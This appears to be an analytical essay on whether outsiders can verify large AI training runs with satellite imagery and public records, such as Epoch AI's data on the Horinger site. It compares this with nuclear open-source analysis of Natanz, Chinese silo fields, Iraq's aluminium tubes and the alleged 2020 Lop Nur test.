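The site's 81,000 H100-equivalents perform at most $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ 8-bit operations a second. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic gets about half of that. At 35% utilisation, within the usual range for large runs, 90 days of work come to

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{20}}{2} \times 0.35 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}.$$

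The estimate is 22 times the EU's threshold and about twice California's. If utilisation is between 15% and 50% and the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the result could range from about $7 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{26}$. The site could therefore certainly pass the EU threshold in three months, and would probably pass California's.

This assumes that the whole site is used to train one model. Epoch's hub counts buildings as a single data centre if they have a common owner or operator and are near each other, typically within 10 km, even if no network connects them. At Horinger, the three operating buildings are in two separate zones. Building 5 alone, with about half of the capacity, could do $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in the same 90 days.

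The calculation also doesn't show that anyone trained a large model there. Huawei might use the chips to answer customers' questions, rent them to hundreds of firms or run many small experiments, and the fans would still run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips where they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. That is a reason to doubt that a large training run is the most likely use of an Ascend site, although developers short of Western chips may train there anyway.

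Dated images are more useful for ruling claims out. Suppose the accuser in the earlier example had named Horinger as the place where State B finished a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in spring 2026. Until May, only Building 1 was running, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken almost two and a half years, but the building had been open for only eleven months. Under the most generous assumptions, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation throughout, the building could barely have finished the run in that time. The accuser would have to name another site that was involved, or explain why Epoch's chip count was far too low.

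### Epoch's conclusions about China

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a report on Horinger on 6 November 2026. Its main finding, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, is that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated the same day, put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, the *AI data centers* page listed it at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%.

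According to Xataka, the report's larger argument is that China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power, so a Chinese site with as much power as an American one would have about 40% of its computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow but not close this decade. It projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028, and Huawei's sister site at Wuhu should reach about 151,000 in December 2027.

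Comparing one Chinese site with the largest in the world is weak evidence about a whole country. Horinger may not even be China's biggest, since the viewer page for Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* shows another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents. The conclusion about China is based mostly on estimates of chip production. Epoch AI has calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The images of Horinger are consistent with those estimates, which would have been harder to reconcile with a site the size of Colossus 2.

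### Announcements against images: Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites with what companies say. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch's hub and drew on its data, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch's methods.

The developer Khazna said it would build a data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. One study compared the company's announcements with satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame seems to have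 neared completion only around August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a discrepancy of about four months is hard to explain by wording alone.

Khazna also pushed back its schedule. In October 2024 it promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to complete the first phase in December 2026. Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and the satellite images fit the later date much better.

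The other site is Colossus in Memphis, the predecessor of Colossus 2, where Musk's company xAI had 200,000 chips. In 2024 the company could get permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12. The study calls the 35 turbines a clear breach of the permits. The case also shows how a check by outsiders can work, because there was a written limit, the turbines stood outdoors where they could be counted, and residents cared. But the decisive pictures came from a chartered aeroplane rather than a satellite, and someone already knew where to send it.

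Two other results from Memphis are less impressive. The author estimated from a third substation's size that it could supply about 150 MW. This matches the local utility's plans, but the utility had already published them, so the comparison was not blind. Epoch's estimates for the site ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published 300 MW but would also have included almost any other plausible figure.

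According to the study, satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites or judging what goes on in a finished one. Clouds block the view, and a neighbour's substation can look like part of the site. A new high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, and the companies that sell them can restrict what they sell. Analysts also have to guess what happened between two images. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch's data, draws a straight line between observations and warns that images from June and November don't show what happened in August.

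### Chip type, chip count and use

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they thought it was hard to determine from the images how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power the site uses. According to the study, analysts can still use images to verify visible construction and roughly estimate capacity, which concedes much of Heim and Pilz's argument.

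Two years of work since then have partly answered the doubt about power. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates a site's power capacity well enough, provided the analysts identify the equipment correctly. Consumption is harder to estimate. Epoch AI says sites typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, but it can't tell from an ordinary image where in that range a particular site falls.

Thermal images might help show whether a data centre is in use. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that it says reveals activity inside a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The company has an interest in the claim, but a busy site would plausibly look warmer than an idle one. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, however, and mining and training both turn electricity into heat, so an outsider could not tell from a warm roof which was going on.

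Heim and Pilz still look mostly right about chips. Satellite images contribute only the power figure. Analysts infer the chip type from sales data, the owner's statements or the opening date, and derive the number of chips from the type. This is tolerable for an ordinary American company, which has few reasons to hide which chips it bought and whose investors are asking anyway. A state that had agreed to limits would have strong reasons to mislead analysts, and could exploit the factor of 2.5 between chip types to do so.

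A more serious limit for anyone trying to verify an agreement on training runs is that images don't show what the chips are computing. Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a site, let alone what they are training there, because AI developers' rental contracts with cloud companies tend to be secret. Its *Google Omaha* page lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", even though a permit confirmed the site's cooling capacity almost to the megawatt.

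### Sites that outsiders would miss

Epoch AI argued at the hub's launch that cooling equipment for billions of dollars' worth of chips is hard to hide. This is true of the giant American sites, whose owners are not trying to hide it, but looking for cooling equipment already fails with some ordinary designs. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of chips. A new 800 MW campus in Inner Mongolia cools its servers with a shared water loop and no central chiller plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, which may leave analysts less to count. The shape of the buildings can also mislead, as with Huawei's data centre in Guizhou province, a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower that is pictured in The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest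 to power AI* (2026).

Underground sites would be even harder to detect, though they must still release their heat somewhere, and there is hardly any public evidence about them. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a hardened military complex might conceal an AI campus. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would hide it. The empty search therefore hardly counts against his suspicion, and neither should change a reader's view much.

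A developer hiding a training run would not need to build underground, because a modest building may be enough. Epoch AI includes sites of roughly 100 MW and above, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and acknowledges that it misses many smaller ones. A 50 MW site as efficient as Colossus 2 would hold about 59,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in eight weeks using 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation. As chips improve, the same run will fit in a smaller building, so a fixed limit on FLOP gets harder to enforce with satellite images each year.

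A developer could also split a training run across several sites. *China is converting farmland into data centers* (Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*) reports a Chinese plan to link existing, dispersed data centres into one network using Huawei's technology. Such a network might not be able to train a single large model efficiently, because the chips have to exchange a great deal of data. If it could, no single site would look big enough to attract attention.

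The developer could instead rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds, and that the foreign part will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Horinger is less than 2% of the current total. An analyst could photograph a rented data centre in a third country as easily as one in Ohio, but the pictures wouldn't identify the tenant. Purchases are better documented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Smuggled and rented chips have no comparable records.

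Coverage outside the United States is thin. In a version of the hub with 86 sites, Globaia counted three in China. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, but elsewhere there may be none to read. The hub's 46% is a share of computing capacity, so large sites count for more, and it averages over countries with very different coverage.

Even so, if we take that figure at face value as the chance that the hub would include a given site, a reader who thought an accusation as likely true as false should lower the probability from 50% to about 35% after learning that the hub had no such site. At the ends of Epoch's range, 30% and 79%, the probability would fall to 41% and 17%. For a Chinese site that its owner wanted to hide, the true chance of inclusion must be well below 30%, so its absence from the hub would be weaker evidence against the accusation.

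## What have nuclear analysts found from public sources, and where did they go wrong?

Epoch AI's hub is a year old, so outsiders have had little chance to check its estimates. Nuclear analysts have published their own estimates since the 1980s, long enough for governments to confirm some and for rival analysts to find serious flaws in others.

### American warheads, counted from paper

The number of warheads in the US arsenal was secret in 1984, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, published the first volume of a reference work on nuclear forces, Cochran, Arkin and Hoenig's *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (1984). The team estimated the arsenal at 26,000 warheads after making many freedom-of-information requests and spending years reading congressional hearings, budgets and unclassified reports. Energy Department officials suspected a leak and called the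 team in to ask where the numbers came from, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil*.

In May 2010 the Obama administration released the true totals, some of them in the fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The table compares them with outside analysts' figures, including two from the mid-1980s article *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* by Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

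| Year | Outside estimate (warheads) | Official figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967, the peak | just under 32,000 | 31,255 | about 2% too high |
| 1984, first estimate | 26,000 | 23,459 | 11% too high |
| 1984, revised later | 23,717 | 23,459 | 1% too high |
| 2009 | 5,100 | 5,113 | 0.3% too low |
| Forecast for 1988 | more than 28,000 | 22,217 in 1989 | about a quarter too high |

The 2009 match was probably partly luck. According to Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the analysts' February 2009 estimate was off by 87 warheads, which is still less than 2%.

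The forecast was much less accurate. Norris and his co-authors expected the government's plans to add about 650 warheads a year, but the stockpile was smaller in 1989 than in 1984. Government forecasters did no better with China. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that the Chinese arsenal would grow from 360 warheads to 818 by 1994, but that did not happen.

The method also depends on how much the country under study publishes. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, took most of their data on both superpowers from US government documents and called the Soviet figures more tentative. When they did not know how many warheads a Soviet missile carried, they assumed the number it could carry or used the counting rules of arms treaties. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported a statement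 by Russia's atomic energy minister in the early 1990s that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than generally believed. If he was right, the usual estimate was 27% too low. But the figure comes from one official's statement, and Russia has no equivalent of the American fact sheet to compare it with.

### Natanz, 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, said that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and near Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security used the group's rough directions to search a satellite company's archive and found an image of the site from 16 September.

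In December the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published the picture with a different interpretation. Judging from the buildings, its analysts thought the site was unlikely to be a fuel plant and could be a uranium enrichment plant, most likely one using gas centrifuges. These machines spin fast to raise the share of the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. IAEA officials visited on 21 February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in a pilot plant, and parts for 1,000 more.

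The analysts had corrected the exiles about what Natanz was for, but no outsider had publicly identified the site before the exiles did. Two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 metres, were already under construction there. The institute said that it had also used confidential sources. The Arms Control Association notes that the institute's conclusion about Arak came from interpreting photographs, while its conclusion about Natanz also drew on "other sources". Readers therefore can't tell what the analysts could have concluded from the images alone.

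*The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) estimated that the plant's two halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges, because they had a combined area of over 60,000 square metres and each centrifuge needs about one square metre. News reports at the time said Iran intended to install 5,000. Both numbers could have been right, since floor space limits how many centrifuges a country can install, but you can't tell from it how many the country will install.

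### The "shed" at Natanz, 2020

On 2 July 2020 Iran's Atomic Energy Organization announced damage to a shed under construction at Natanz and published a photograph. Analysts matched the photograph to satellite images and identified the building as a workshop for assembling centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Mysterious Fire and Explosion in the New Natanz Advanced Centrifuge Assembly Facility*. Fabian Hinz of the James Martin Center reached the same conclusion from satellite images and an Iranian state television programme about the plant, according to PBS's *Fire at Iran nuclear site hit centrifuge facility, analysts say*. Within days Iran confirmed that a fire had badly damaged a new centrifuge assembly centre, as DW's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility damaged in fire* (2020) reported.

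Iran's confirmation is good evidence because it contradicted the government's first account. The two groups' agreement is weaker evidence because they looked at much the same images. The analysts could work quickly because the institute had already followed the building's construction and written a report on it. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) give its opening date as 2018 in *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz*. By 8 July they had used images from the 4th and 5th to judge that the main hall was probably damaged beyond repair.

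### Chinese silo fields, 2021

The discovery of China's new missile silos began when Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) saw a clip of a military exercise on Chinese state television and worked out where it had taken place. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes the site as a previously unknown training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, with new types of silo under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they also gave analysts a distinctive shape to look for.

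In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center, found 120 construction sites with such shelters near Yumen, in Gansu province. They stood about 3 km apart across some 700 square miles of desert, and trenches connected groups of ten to what may be launch control centres. Lewis and Eveleth say in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that Eveleth could not have found the field without a satellite company that photographs huge areas almost daily, at 3 metres per pixel. A high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles.

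A month later Matt Korda and Kristensen announced a second field near Hami. Roderick Lee, of a research institute at the US Air Force's Air University, found the third, near Ordos, using free European satellite images. He worked for the government, so he does not count as an independent analyst. The three fields together have room for about 320 silos.

| Field | Start of construction | Public discovery | Delay |
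|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | late June 2021 | 15 months |
| Hami | February or March 2021 | late July 2021 | 5 months |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | mid-August 2021 | 3 to 4 months |

Most of these dates come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China's nuclear missile silo expansion* (2021). Analysts found all three fields within about seven weeks, although China had started building them more than a year apart, so knowing what to look for probably mattered more than how far construction had progressed. Lewis and Eveleth corrected an early statement that work at Yumen had begun after February 2021, because they had overlooked some construction in older images.

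US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, responded by posting a link to a *New York Times* report on the Hami field. Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, joked that "I usually have to pay someone to do that" and encouraged people to keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. The command also rejected a suggestion, made in Chinese media and elsewhere, that the sites were wind farms. The command has far better satellites than the analysts, so its confirmation is some evidence that they were right. But the Pentagon published no images, and the discoveries helped its case for spending more on nuclear weapons. The analysts' pictures are better public evidence because anyone can examine them.

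Counting the silos does not reveal how many missiles they hold. Lewis suspected a shell game, in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to hit every silo. Eveleth was neutral on the idea. The United States once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles, or 23 per missile. At that ratio, Yumen would hold about five missiles. If every silo held one missile, and each missile carried two warheads, as in earlier tests, Yumen alone would hold 240 warheads.

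Four years later, *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, 2025) still listed how many silos China will fill and how many warheads each missile carries among the unknowns. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) argues that FAS and the Pentagon both significantly underestimate China's arsenal. China has published no official total that would settle the matter, as the American figures did in 2010.

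### The 3,000 warheads that weren't there

Ten years before the silo finds, Phillip Karber and his students at Georgetown University claimed that China might already have as many as 3,000 warheads. They had spent years collecting material on the tunnels of China's missile forces, and other analysts didn't dispute that the tunnels existed. But the warhead figure was 10 to 15 times most estimates, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, and it did not hold up when independent analysts examined where it came from and what an arsenal that size would require.

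Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, started with plutonium. An arsenal of 3,000 modern warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes, or 3 to 4 kg each, and China had about 1.8 tonnes left from its past production. That is enough for at most

$$\frac{1{,}800 \text{ kg}}{4 \text{ kg}} = 450 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{1{,}800 \text{ kg}}{3 \text{ kg}} = 600$$

warheads. Even the highest public estimate of China's production, 5 tonnes, would yield fewer than 1,700. Kristensen also pointed out that the study had counted missiles that carry conventional explosives.

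The Georgetown team also misread a satellite image, identifying a valley near Kunming as a base for the DF-31, a large truck-carried missile. Kristensen laid a picture of the launcher over the image at the same scale and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the place looked more like an ammunition depot.

Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the sources for Phil Karber's slides on China's nuclear arsenal. According to Lewis's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), the slides cited Chinese blog posts, which repeated an essay that someone had copied from a 1995 internet discussion. An anonymous poster there had invented a list of nuclear factories after reading a mathematics professor's summary of an article in a Hong Kong magazine. Kulacki found the magazine in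 Hong Kong. Its breakdown of the arsenal (40% bombs, 34% strategic missiles, 25% tactical missiles, 1% mines) closely resembled one that an American writer had published in 1986 (44%, 34%, 20% and 2%). Several apparently Chinese sources therefore seem to have repeated one old American guess.

In August 2012 the head of US Strategic Command said that China had "several hundred" warheads, which fits the 240 that Kristensen and a colleague had estimated. But Kristensen says in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* that their estimate was based partly on statements by US intelligence, so the two figures were not independent. The plutonium calculation is the stronger argument because it would hold even if both figures were somewhat wrong, though it could not be used to predict the arsenal's future size. In 2011 Kristensen had concluded from a US intelligence assessment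 that no vast expansion was in sight.

### Zegart on the risks and benefits

Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford University, counted 17 major groups or players that track illicit nuclear activities. In Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy*, she describes them and says she thinks they do more good than harm because they help intelligence agencies check claims. Governments can share the groups' findings freely because none of the work is classified, and people from many backgrounds can challenge a conclusion that only a few officials might otherwise see.

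Zegart also describes how amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site, and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a hidden nuclear facility. She says the Georgetown claim led to congressional hearings and made officials spend time defending estimates that were already right. She worries that someone could produce the same effect by deliberately planting a false story.

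The exile group that had revealed Natanz was badly wrong in 2015, when it claimed that a company called Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. Lewis's team refuted the claim within a week. A 3D model showed that the basement was too small for the equipment, and satellite images showed no construction at the time the facility was allegedly built. The group's photograph of a lead door, supposedly proof of radioactive material, came from a commercial website. The team also found a man who had visited the office and who said that the company regularly invited foreign contractors there.

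Zegart's third worry is that publishing a method teaches the other side how to defeat it. David Schmerler of the James Martin Center worked out the size of a North Korean nuclear device by comparing it with objects in the room where it was photographed. The next warhead photograph was taken in an almost empty room, though Zegart says nobody knows whether his work was the reason. The link is clearer in AI, where OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after a warning from Carlini and colleagues.

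Quality control is the obvious remedy for the first kind of error. Zegart (2023), in *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, notes that intelligence agencies require formal peer review, while outside analysts review one another informally, if at all. Informal review worked well on the Georgetown claim, but only after the claim had made headlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* calls the work "as much art as science" and says it can take years to learn. The Federation now runs courses that teach beginners not to sacrifice accuracy to be first.

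### Nuclear traces and AI traces

Natanz, the assembly building and the silos were large, fixed and slow to build, and analysts could use older images to work out when construction began. American warheads are small and were never visible to analysts, who based their count on the records of a government that debates its weapons budget in public. The nearest AI equivalents of those records are permits and company filings, which rarely contain information about a particular training run.

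Data centres usually take longer to build than the 15 months for which the Yumen silo field went unnoticed, so outsiders have time to find them. But they are harder to pick out in satellite images. Images with 3-metre pixels were enough for Eveleth, who was looking for identical domes on a regular grid in an empty desert. Telling a data centre from a warehouse by its fans takes images about ten times sharper. Searching a whole country at that resolution would require an enormous number of expensive images, which is probably one reason Epoch AI usually learns of sites from the news.

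The training run itself is much harder for outside analysts to detect. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP can finish in a month, while even the fastest silo discovery took at least three. When the run ends, the chips start on other work and the building looks the same. The finished model is a file, and even one the size of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a portable drive.

Analysts get around the smallness of warheads by estimating how much plutonium a country has made. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate its supply of chips, but that sets a far looser limit. A warhead uses up its plutonium for as long as it exists, whereas a chip can work on one model after another. If the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to China could all work together at 35% utilisation, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take

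$$\frac{10^{26}}{4.6 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.35} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{4} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 17 hours. Just 1% of them could finish it in about ten weeks. China's plutonium supply was enough to refute the claim of 3,000 warheads, but its chip supply could not refute a claim about one undeclared training run.

The nuclear successes also don't show how often analysts find a site that is there, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. Without that rate, a reader can't tell how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. In early 2021, outsiders had not yet found the silos at Yumen, a year after construction began.

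The 2020 fire is a more promising precedent for AI. Analysts could contradict Iran's account within days because they had followed the building since its construction. Epoch AI's dated images of known data centres, such as Horinger, could let outsiders test an accusation about one of those sites just as quickly.

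## Can public analysis test a government's intelligence claim?

When an intelligence service makes an accusation, outsiders usually have less evidence than they did after the 2020 fire at Natanz, because the accuser chooses which facts to release. The United States has accused Iraq of buying parts for uranium enrichment, China of hiding a nuclear test, and Chinese AI developers of using forbidden chips and copying American models. It released a different amount of evidence each time.

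### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The tubes were 81 mm across and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. In September 2002, Bush administration officials made the CIA's claim public while arguing for war, and the president repeated it at the United Nations.

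The Institute for Science and International Security, whose analysts would identify Natanz that December, published a critique on 23 September. The institute accepted that the tubes could indicate a centrifuge programme but questioned whether they were specifically for centrifuges, and reported that government experts disagreed about this. It also argued that trying to buy tubes did not show that Iraq had a working enrichment plant.

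Because the dimensions were public, outsiders could check the claim with textbook physics. The stress in the thin wall of a spinning tube is

$$\sigma = \rho v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the metal and $v$ the speed of the rim. Thickness does not appear in the formula, so a thicker wall doesn't let a rotor spin any faster. It only makes the rotor heavier, about 2 kg for the Iraqi tubes against 0.6 kg with the wall of around 1 mm that a rotor this narrow would normally have. Iraq would have had to machine down the walls of thousands of tubes. A rocket casing has to hold the pressure $p$ of burning propellant, and there the stress is $\sigma = pr/t$, where $r$ is the radius and $t$ the thickness, so a thick wall is useful.

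This made rockets the better explanation but did not rule out centrifuges, because a state with few suppliers might settle for poor rotors. Secretary of State Colin Powell defended the CIA's view at the Security Council in February 2003, saying that Iraq had specified the tubes far more precisely than the United States specified comparable rockets. Outsiders could not establish what Iraq intended, but inspectors in Iraq had a much better chance. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that his staff's field work and document review had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

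The invasion began 13 days later. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the information available to the agencies had indicated the tubes were for rockets, and the American-led search team in Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group, reached the same view that autumn. The institute had rightly questioned the claim six months before the war, but the administration still used the tubes to argue for invading. The criticism also wasn't wholly independent. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts had already objected in secret, and the institute knew of the disagreement from people close to it. The public debate therefore depended partly on someone being willing to describe a dispute inside the government.

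### A small signal from western China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 (Michigan Public, 2026). He said China had muffled the blast to hide it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns". China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. Just before making the accusation, DiNanno had mentioned President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others.

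DiNanno gave a date but no measurement. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nur, China's old test site about 720 km away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to Brumfiel (2026), *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, the test-ban treaty's secretariat, had answered DiNanno on the day of his speech. He said that the CTBTO's network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later, in a statement released by the CTBTO (2026), he said that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18 UTC on that date. The network can identify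 events consistent with nuclear tests from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards. These events were far below that level, so the data alone could not establish their cause.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, says it is unclear why Floyd's account changed and suggests that the Americans and the secretariat may have been in contact. Floyd's two statements are compatible, since a network can record a signal too weak to classify. But few readers of the first would have guessed that the network had recorded anything at that hour.

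The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the CTBTO's network, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) explains. The American claim and the secretariat's statement therefore rest on much the same recording, so their agreement that something happened at 9:18 counts as one observation. But NORSAR, which receives the network's data on Norway's behalf, was able to check the recording itself and found the signal.

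### Explosion or earthquake?

Rock carries two main kinds of seismic wave. Compressional waves (P) push the rock back and forth along the direction of travel, and shear waves (S) move it from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so it produces mostly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. Seismologists therefore compare the strength of the P and S waves, and a high P/S ratio suggests an explosion.

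The comparison can be very powerful with good data. In *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017), seismologists compared North Korea's nuclear tests with six small aftershocks that followed them. Based on measurements at a single South Korean station, each aftershock had less than a 0.004% chance of belonging with the explosions. The seismologists had several known explosions from the same place and recordings from several stations, but they still warned that their result could not be applied to ordinary earthquakes in the area.

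Seismologists had a faint signal from one good station for 22 June 2020. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the wave ratio was consistent with an explosion but that the event could still have been natural. NORSAR added in its 19 February release, which Liang quotes, that small earthquakes can produce similar patterns when only one high-quality station records them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

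Outsiders can learn more from a stronger signal. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared recordings of a magnitude 4.8 event near the site with those of earlier earthquakes and China's old tests, and found it more like the earthquakes. Its waves had roughly 110 times the amplitude of those from the 2020 event, since each step of one in magnitude means a tenfold increase in amplitude.

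The event's size is no easier to interpret. A formula that seismologists often use for explosions in hard rock is

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y,$$

where $m$ is the magnitude and $Y$ the yield in kilotonnes. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 5 tonnes of TNT, inside the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that Osugi attributes to NORSAR. A blast of 500 tonnes gives 4.2. That fits what Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found in the CTBTO's own catalogue for a wide area around Lop Nur, which is complete only above about magnitude 4.0.

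A five-tonne explosion is small for a nuclear test but ordinary for a chemical blast. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright argues in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have produced the signal. He also argues that nothing released so far shows the event was nuclear, man-made or even at the test site.

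### How decoupling would hide a test

The American explanation for the small magnitude is decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong shock. In a cavity, hot gas fills the space first and presses on the walls more gently. If the cavity is large enough, the walls spring back instead of breaking, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

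The United States tried this in a Mississippi salt dome, and the Soviet Union ran a similar test. How well it works depends on the cavity. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report in which the record reduction in apparent yield is 70-fold in salt and the expected reduction in harder rock is 20- to 40-fold. Kitov cites experiments with chemical explosives in long, tunnel-like cavities, where the reduction was 5- to 10-fold. The table applies these factors to NORSAR's range.

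| Setting | Reduction | Real yield if the signal looks like 3 tonnes | Real yield if it looks like 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid rock, no cavity | none | 3 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 30 tonnes | 75 to 150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60 to 120 tonnes | 300 to 600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 times | 210 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

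The same weak seismic signal could therefore come from a quarry blast or a one-kilotonne test. Liang says China held its known tests in granite and other hard rock, but the site lies by a dried-up salt lake, and analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington consider it geologically suited to decoupling.

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site on the day of the alleged test. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away. They call the imagery inconclusive because Lop Nur is large and a test in a tunnel may leave no mark on the surface.

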